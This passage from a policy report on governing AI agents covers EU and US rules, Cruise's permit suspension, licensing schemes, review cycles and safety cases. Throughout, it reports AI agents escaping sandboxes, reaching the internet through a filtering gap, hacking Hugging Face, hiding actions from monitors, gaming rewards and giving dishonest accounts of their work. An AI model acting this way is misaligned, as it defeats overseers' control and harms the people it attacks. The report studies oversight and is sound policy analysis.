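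That argument has some merit, since a lone pause does little good if customers and researchers move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. But a pledge to pause is only useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew this one because those reasons looked too strong. The company had written the rule, judged its own compliance and could change the text. Anthropic still paused some of its work after the incidents in the summer of 2026, when the pledge was no longer in place, so a written commitment may matter less than public pressure. A law that bound every large developer would answer Anthropic's objection, because no competitor could take advantage of the pause.

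### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act has such rules for general-purpose models, including the language models behind most agents. These rules, which are separate from the postponed duties for high-risk systems, took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

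Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows it to fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

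The rules are weaker at the earlier steps. "Systemic risk" is a broad term, and much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, so the five days would have started only then. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

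These rules apply to models, so they barely address where an agent may operate. *BEYOND TRAINING* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but sets no threshold for the computing used to run it afterwards. A developer can make a model more capable without adding to the training total by giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each task.

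It is uncertain how far the Act applies to internal deployment. Its preamble exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for internally deployed systems, but adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would operate in practice. A hacking test on a developer's own network might look purely internal until an agent escapes. The Commission has the most leverage over a developer that also sells the model in Europe, because the developer would lose that business.

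### Audits in Illinois and California

Some American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law regulates internal use mostly by requiring documents, and a framework can describe a monitor accurately without anybody noticing that the monitor never ran on the most dangerous tests.

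Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor could find a gap like OpenAI's, because the missing monitors were a lasting fault that anybody might have noticed by comparing a list of tests with a list of monitors. A yearly audit is much less likely to stop an attack that is under way. OpenAI's staff saw the first forbidden internet access in late May, and the break-in followed in July, so the whole sequence could fit between two audits.

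California's SB 813 and AB 1405 create a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This addresses a weakness of the White House accord, which let a company hire any auditor it considered independent. However, the laws improve only the detection step, because even a competent auditor can do little alone if the developer ignores the report.

Under the version of SB 813 that its sponsor introduced in 2025, private bodies licensed by the state would have certified developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. Such a reward gives companies a reason to invite inspection, but it can also protect a developer from lawsuits by people its agent harms if the certifier misses a problem.

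### How California took Cruise's cars off the road

California can act much faster against a driverless car. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

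The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits, had asked the company in August to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. Cruise's staff met DMV officials the day after the October crash. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise's staff showed ended when the car first stopped, and they didn't mention that it had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October.

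Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to rely on the video instead of describing the events, but had trouble with the internet connection. Employees who knew about the dragging did not point it out. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive officials, but it criticised the company's leadership and its hostile attitude to regulators.

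On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a human driver ready to take over. Two days later, the company stopped its driverless cars across the country.

Because Cruise needed a permit, the DMV could stop its cars first and let it argue afterwards, without having to prove in court that the company had been careless. Carelessness would have been hard to prove, since a human driver had caused the first collision and experts could have argued for years about what a careful company would have programmed the car to do. The missing video was a separate mark against Cruise, because an operator that needs permission has to keep the regulator's trust. If Cruise had ignored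 the order, anyone could have spotted its driverless cars on the street.

Losing the right to operate also had much larger consequences for Cruise than the fines did. Over the following year, Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million in fines and penalties to three state and federal authorities, including $500,000 for submitting a false report. This was a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent billions of dollars. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, although the suspension was not its only reason.

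Permits have their own weaknesses. Cruise held valid permits on the night of the crash, so the DMV's approval had not made the car safe. The DMV also learned about the dragging partly by luck. A regulator that issues permits for agents would have to understand them well enough to write sensible conditions. Above all, outsiders cannot see an agent running inside a developer's data centre as they can see a car on a public road. The regulator would therefore need a list of running agents and a way to check it. Even OpenAI lacked these when it tried to shut down its own agents in July.

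California let Cruise keep one of its permits, and a similar approach would suit agents well. A regulator could let a developer continue its work but require a person to approve every outside connection until the developer had fixed the fault.

### Bills in Congress

No federal agency in the United States issues permits for agents. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary way for developers to give the government early access to models, and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Even without mandatory licensing, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

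Congress is considering several proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys many of them, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has circulated.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who could act | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Allow an emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment and internal use |
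| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a means of shutdown; allow a shutdown order after certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of Homeland Security | The most powerful AI systems |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Set security standards for organisations that use agents | NIST, which writes the standards | Agents inside an organisation's network |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make operators and developers liable for hacking by agents | Federal and state attorneys general | Agents that cause or attempt a hack |
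| American AI Security Act | Require a government review before a powerful model's deployment | Commerce Department and National Security Agency | Models about to enter use |
| Anthropic's draft | Allow the government to ask for a halt | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use of a model |

The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to a law on confinement. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed it in September, after the Hugging Face attack. Its standards would cover how to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026). The standards would help the hospital decide what to ask of a vendor, but somebody would still have to check compliance and impose consequences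 for violations.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A regulator could test this capability in advance by ordering a drill and timing it. Under such a duty, OpenAI might have learned before July that it could not find every agent it needed to stop.

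Proposals since October have mostly focused on liability and pre-release reviews. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Liability would depend on damage rather than on whether a product is for sale, so the bill should cover an internal test that goes wrong. But courts would have to decide which precautions were reasonable, a kind of dispute the DMV avoided with Cruise. Attorneys general could also ask a court to block an operator or developer, which might work faster than a claim for damages.

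The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would work more like a permit. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before deploying it, and would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. The review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Reviewers would look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, so they could correctly approve a model without learning whether its developer monitors the agents it runs internally.

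Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only by showing a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less damage, so the government would have had to persuade a judge that the same agents were about to do much worse. Outside evaluators would report an imminent risk within 72 hours, about as long as that attack lasted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

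A high standard of proof protects developers from a government that wants to punish a company for political reasons, and involving a judge protects them further. That standard seems better suited to withdrawing a model that thousands of customers rely on than to pausing one internal test. A pause of a few days is much less disruptive and could reasonably require less proof.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which she published on 7 October, deals more directly with containment, though it is an outline rather than a finished bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that NIST would write standards for risks including agents escaping secure test environments, and that independent auditors would check compliance before a model's release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative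 Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and may proceed without its Republican co-author. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but the president, who has rejected new AI rules, can veto what they pass.

### Cutting an agent off from outside

An agent also depends on companies that can refuse to serve it, including the operator of its data centre, the owners of the websites it visits and the banks that carry out its payments. They can refuse without a new law.

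Ansari describes proposals for computing providers to check who their customers are, keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to prevent money laundering. Checking is simplest when a customer rents thousands of chips for months to train a model. It is harder when agents send millions of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. A provider that inspects each request also learns a lot about its users. Even then, an agent that attacks a company can look much like one that the company has asked to test its security.

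Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they run. A major provider already sells the underlying technology for 15 of them. This is encouraging for regulators when companies cooperate, but Ansari finds none of the 20 adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Retraining a model can also remove the controls inside it, though controls on the provider's platform can survive. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, but a second rater checked seven and gave exactly the same rating for five.

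Website operators can block an agent only if they can recognise it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser to get into customers' accounts. Perplexity argued that people should be free to choose an agent to shop for them. Both positions are understandable, because a shop has to protect its customers' accounts but may also want to keep a competitor's agent away from its customers.

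In 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a system that lets a registered agent prove its identity to a shop. If enough shops required this, a payment company could shut an agent out of all of them at once by cancelling its registration, much as suspending Cruise's permit took its cars off California's streets. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would give verified agents access to major online platforms, which could make losing registration a harsher penalty. These checks would still not stop an agent that used a stolen card and a person's browser.

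*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) goes further and proposes building the permission into the hardware. An agent's chips would run only with a signed licence that contains a computing budget and an expiry date. The chip could check the licence without a network connection. When the licence ran out, the agent would stop unless somebody renewed it, even if nobody had noticed a problem or won an argument for stopping it.

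In their scheme, the people whom the agent affects decide on renewal. Each person receives credits and can spend them for or against the agent. To measure how broad the support is, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the sum:

*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₘ)²

If five supporters spend 4 credits each, their side scores (5 × √4)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 credits scores 36. If the lead of 64 exceeds a set margin, the agent can continue, even though the opponent spent more than the supporters' combined 20 credits. A new agent may need a larger lead than one that is already running. A separate safety limit, based on outside tests, caps the agent's computing time regardless of its support. The agent itself has no credits to spend.

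The formula makes false identities very valuable. If the opponent could pose as 36 people who each spend one credit, her score would rise from 36 to 36² = 1,296. The scheme assumes that somebody else has already verified each person. Chandra and colleagues regard a different kind of manipulation as the main open question, because the agent might influence the people who vote on it. They also exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme, because a vote is the wrong way to decide on such risks.

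An expiring licence can be useful without a vote. A regulator could renew the licence for a developer's riskiest tests each week, or the hospital's board could renew the invoice agent's licence each month. When its licence expired, the agent would need a short grace period to finish recording its last payment, during which it could not start new tasks. The larger obstacle is that chips would have to enforce the licence reliably, and the technology for this is still at the prototype stage.

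### Where enforcement runs out

The restrictions are hardest to enforce on open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall them, see who runs them or stop an agent that uses them. A user can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it on machines that no cloud provider monitors. Someone who wants to evade the rules can therefore avoid the developer, the auditor and the payment company's register all at once.

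Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall in 2026. A restriction on hosted agents may therefore delay a determined attacker by only a few months. The full 60 days of review under the American AI Security Act would use up half of that lead. Four months is still useful if somebody tells software companies about the weaknesses the new model can find and the companies use the time to fix them.

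The restrictions can still reach many users of open-weight models. The largest of these models need expensive hardware, so many people who use them rent it from a cloud provider that can cut them off, although Ansari warns that smaller and more efficient models are eroding this advantage. A law can also bind the deployer when it cannot bind the developer. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it still has an address, a bank account and auditors, and it can confine the agent with the same account permissions and network rules. Public bodies can also refuse particular models. MeriTalk describes a bill that would ban Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. That leaves anonymous users with their own hardware, whom nobody can reach.

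National borders also weaken enforcement against hosted agents. During a test, one of OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government portal, but Australia had no say in the test and its regulators could not inspect it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment, and that fewer than 30% had such arrangements for reporting incidents. It also found a particular gap in how countries share information with each other, so an agent's victims may live in a country that has nobody to receive a warning.

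Controlling chips gives a government some influence abroad. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent computing time on restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this loophole. They also note that Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The loophole was known for years before it was addressed, which is a reason to be cautious about relying mainly on hardware to control agents.

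### Checking the action instead of the agent

Many important actions still need an institution's cooperation, whatever model proposed them. A bank has to transfer the money, a pharmacy has to supply the drug and a land registry has to record the sale. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, builds on this by applying controls to the action. Societies have long regulated doctors this way, requiring a valid licence to prescribe a controlled drug without restricting what the doctor thinks about the patient.

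In this design, the agent cannot carry out a high-risk action itself. To pay a supplier, the invoice agent sends a request to a central program, which replies with a random number for that request and a list of the evidence required. The agent might have to collect statements from the purchasing system that the order is valid, from a company register that the supplier exists, and from the department concerned that the service took place. Each source includes the request's number and an expiry time in its statement and signs it with a secret key that the agent does not hold. The agent therefore cannot forge a statement or reuse one from an earlier payment. The central program checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule to decide whether to pay, and it refuses if anything is missing.

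These checks would probably have stopped the payment to the false supplier described earlier, because no department could have confirmed a service that nobody delivered. A bank could also apply them to an agent built on an open-weight model in another country, without knowing which model the agent used.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. The program can verify that a department signed a statement but not that the statement is true. The facts may change between the check and the payment. An agent could also reach a harmful goal through a series of steps that each pass, as a corrupt doctor can with prescriptions. The design covers only the actions an organisation has listed as high-risk, and so far it is a proof of concept.

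Providing the statements also takes time. At 300 invoices a day and three statements per invoice, the hospital would need 900 statements a day. Software could produce most of them, but a person usually has to confirm that a cleaner came or a machine was repaired. If busy staff start to sign without checking, the rubber-stamping will happen on the wards instead of in the finance office. The hospital could limit the burden by asking for a person's confirmation only for new suppliers and larger sums, and for a sample of the rest.

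Hacking is the largest exception, because an intruder does not ask an institution for approval. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took code and ran programs on its servers without needing a bank, a pharmacy or a registry. An attacker who wants money eventually has to move it through a payment system, where somebody may stop it. But a hospital has to rely on its own security to stop an attacker from copying patients' records or shutting down its computers.

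## How often the limits are reviewed

The hospital chose its invoice agent's limits after looking at one model, a few tools and a trial on past invoices. All of these change, so somebody has to look at the limits again. The review cycle is the interval, or the triggering event, at which an organisation re-examines an agent's limits and supervision.

### Why limits go out of date

A vendor may replace the model inside an agent, and a newer model is not always better behaved. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, or how closely a model does what people want. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the new version was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to continue without asking permission. If OpenAI had released it, customers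 who had relaxed their approval rules because the old model usually asked first could no longer have relied on the model to ask.

Tools change as well. If the company behind the hospital's payment system adds instant foreign transfers, the agent may be able to make them through an address the hospital approved a year ago. Users also give the agent new tasks. Staff who trust it with invoices may start forwarding contracts to it, although nobody has tested whether it understands them.

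The hospital's evidence becomes outdated even if the hospital changes nothing. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "exogenous feedback" for changes that a system causes in its surroundings. For example, fraudsters who learn the agent's payment limit will start sending invoices just below it. The hospital's original trial could not have included these invoices, because there was no agent to exploit yet.

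Checking can also fall behind the work it covers. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. It reinstated each flagged environment only after fixing it.

### Reviews by date and by event

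A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. It can reveal gradual changes, such as staff forwarding contracts more often. An event review follows a trigger, such as a new model, a new tool or an incident. It happens sooner than the next calendar review, but only if somebody notices the event and recognises its importance.

Suppose reviews are *T* months apart and a problem arises at a random time between them. The average wait for the next review is *T*/2 months. If triggers catch a share *p* of problems immediately, the average wait falls to (1 − *p*)*T*/2 months. With yearly reviews, the average is six months without triggers and 1.2 months with triggers that catch 80% of problems. The latter is slightly better than quarterly reviews without triggers (1.5 months). But with yearly reviews, the problems that triggers miss still go unreviewed for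 six months on average, so an organisation needs fixed review dates too.

AI developers' early safety policies used both methods. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covered three policies, found that developers typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The triggers during training often depended on computing power. OpenAI's original 2023 framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing used in training doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, allowed a fourfold increase between tests but also required tests every three months.

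*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that a fourfold increase in computing might be too large a gap between tests. One important ability, learning from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase, so a dangerous one might plausibly emerge within a threefold increase and go unnoticed until the next test. Smaller steps reduce this risk, but tests triggered by training cannot detect improvements that come from better tools after training, which Anthropic's three-month rule could catch.

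OpenAI later put more emphasis on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Capability is a more relevant trigger than computing power, but it works only if tests reveal the capability in time.

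### Reward Reports

In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed one of the early full designs for such reviews. A Reward Report is a document that the organisation behind a learning system keeps updating for as long as the system is in use. It records what the system is supposed to achieve, whom it affects, how it works and how well it does in tests. The last of its six parts, on maintenance, covers the review cycle:

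- The reporting interval, with an explanation of why the organisation chose it.
- The events that require an earlier update. One example is a defined group with the power to demand an audit, and another is a safety measure that moves outside a set range.
- A changelog that records each change, the reason for it and what the organisation has learned since the previous report.

The organisation must also state who is responsible for the system and for completing the periodic reports, because a review is easy to postpone when everyone shares responsibility for it.

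The design differs from a model card mainly in its changelog. A model card describes a model at one point in time, so the hospital could use one to learn how accurate its agent was at release. The hospital could also learn from the changelog that somebody raised the payment limit in March because of a backlog of bills, and that the backlog ended in April. A reviewer would then have good reason to lower the limit again.

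Gilbert and colleagues tried the format on several systems, including BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using people's feedback. The exercise raised questions that a description of the model alone would not answer, such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public use. But it only demonstrated the format and doesn't show that the reports prevent harm.

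Parts of this design have since become common, although they may not have come from this paper. Anthropic publishes successive risk reports, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any major change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, which works much like a changelog. Examples of a defined group that can demand an audit are harder to find. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close. It lets a panel of independent scientists warn the European Commission about a general-purpose model, but the Commission decides whether to investigate.

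### How far agents can advance between reviews

METR measures an agent's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. If this time doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between reviews *T* months apart. In 2025, METR estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while estimates for more recent models are closer to four months.

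| Time between reviews | Growth if *d* = 4 | Growth if *d* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

If agents can complete one-hour tasks at one yearly review, by the next they could complete tasks that take a full working day if *d* is four months, or a little over three hours if *d* is seven months. Agents could improve just as much between Illinois's yearly audits. A company that wants to review its limits before the task length doubles should set *T* no larger than *d*.

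Nobody knows *d* precisely, and it may change. The uncertainty matters much less for short intervals, because the two assumptions give similar answers over three months but very different ones over a year. This is another reason to review the limits often.

An agent that completes tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous, and the tests mostly use software tasks that a program can score. How much a more capable model weakens a limit depends on what the limit relies on. The hospital's $100,000 daily cap restricts losses just as well with a more capable model, provided the agent cannot change it, so the hospital could review the cap once a year. The hospital should re-examine the virtual machine every time the vendor changes the model, because a more capable agent might escape it.

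### Deadlines in law and in practice

Laws set deadlines for reporting incidents more often than they set dates for reviewing limits.

| Rule or practice | After an incident | On a calendar |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Continuous monitoring, with no fixed date for a new report |
| EU code of practice, most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | An updated report on the model every six months, with exceptions |
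| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Anthropic's own reports | Separate posts about incidents | Risk reports in April and August 2026 |

The legal deadlines for reporting incidents start only when a company learns of the incident or of its model's involvement, so they don't speed up detection. A company could also report every incident on time without changing the agent's limits.

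California's quarterly summaries are the calendar rule most relevant to internal deployment. At four months per doubling, task length would grow by a factor of 1.7 between summaries, much less than between yearly audits. However, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. The summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and California's public records law does not require the office to release them, so outsiders cannot check whether a summary led anyone to tighten a limit.

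A summary also can't be more thorough than the assessment behind it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for both the California law and the EU rules, applies to models it has deployed externally. It applies to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The internal provision would cover an agent that disabled its monitor, but perhaps not the one that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

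Anthropic's two reports in 2026 were four months apart, close to the faster estimate of the doubling time. The August report described its monitoring of internal coding agents in detail. But more frequent reports would not have exposed the gap in its monitoring of outside partners' evaluations unless somebody had thought to include those evaluations.

### Who decides to loosen a limit

Almost everyone agrees that limits should be tightened after an incident. Deciding when to loosen them is harder, because the developer has the same conflict of interest that can make it slow to halt an agent. But there are good reasons to loosen a restriction that no longer reduces risk, since it wastes money and staff time that could go to better safeguards. Safeguards can also require a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers,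 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Developers mostly leave these decisions to their own committees. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans 2025 Edition* describes how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of its board. Google DeepMind's internal councils review its response plans. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

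An agent's limits also loosen during ordinary development, because a model gains access as it moves from research to internal use and then to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each move. It adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that the board's committee may oversee them. An outsider cannot tell from this which decisions those bodies examine.

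According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch the kinds of behaviour it found. This is a sensible goal, but "reliably" could mean catching 90% of cases or 99.99%. The condition also doesn't specify how many tests are enough or require an outsider to agree.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked every known case, but they could still miss others. If a safeguard blocks all *n* independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Blocking 20 out of 20 is compatible with missing up to about 14% of similar cases, and blocking 300 out of 300 would reduce that to about 1%. This calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tests, so the company should test with cases that its engineers did not see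 when they built the safeguards. METR's team at Anthropic could supply such cases and publish the result.

Anthropic sets more specific conditions for resuming its paused training environments. Some can return after a manual review, and others must wait for an updated classifier. An outside evaluator with access to the records could check whether these steps took place, but not necessarily whether the reviewers did them well.

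In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", without saying how much would be enough. It set a clearer condition after a September incident in which an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more testing. It also decided never to resume training that model.

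For the tests, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training without internet access on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said the tests had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This standard allows for routes that are harder to exploit.

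The tests are fairly persuasive evidence because they found so much. If they had found nothing, outsiders might have wondered how hard the agents had tried. But OpenAI designed the tests, judged the results and announced the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw in a separate pilot review earlier in the year that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

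OpenAI's September condition is easier to check than Anthropic's because it required particular actions, and an evaluator with access could repeat the tests. Anthropic's condition concerns how well the safeguards work, which matters more, but nobody can check it properly without a number. A better rule would state the required detection rate in advance, let an outsider choose some of the tests, and require the decision to be published before the limit changes.

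### Safety cases

Other dangerous industries deal with this problem by requiring a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer makes a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, so a reviewer can see which claims fail if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

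OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. For the same reason, a developer can't simply reuse the previous model's case.

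Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should attack their own sandboxes using copies of the model from the current training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and block a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior leaders should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

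These rules would make it harder for one ambitious manager to push a run through, but every reviewer would still work for the company. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need other rules for agents that its employees or customers use.

The September incident shows how a safety case can help even when it is wrong. OpenAI had written one for that run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The monitor detected the agent, but the expected automatic stop did not happen, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The safety case lacked a necessary claim that an alert would stop the run quickly. OpenAI's new guidelines include an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a serious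 alert in time.

OpenAI has since connected safety cases to the controls on its computers. The Insider's Russian article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, which tracks every research job. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, so staff can halt a job within 35 seconds by withdrawing permission. If Control Room fails, models used in frontier research stop until it recovers. Control Room can enforce the approval requirement, but people still have to judge whether a safety case deserves approval. OpenAI could give each approval an expiry date, which would force scheduled reviews.

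According to Mowshowitz, an outside organisation, Apollo Research, will soon assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence against any of these would give OpenAI a specific reason to tighten a limit. Mowshowitz is unsure whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thinks fully carrying it out would greatly improve on current practice.

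By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed a wider version, in which companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring the level partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold's criteria on how well people can monitor the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

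The hospital could write a one-page safety case for its invoice agent. The main claim might be that the agent cannot lose more than $100,000 before somebody notices. This claim assumes that the payment system enforces the daily cap, that the agent cannot change the cap, and that a clerk checks the payments every evening. If any of these assumptions fails, the hospital should review the limits. For example, if the clerk is away and nobody replaces her, the main claim no longer holds, and the finance director should lower the cap or switch the agent off until somebody takes over.
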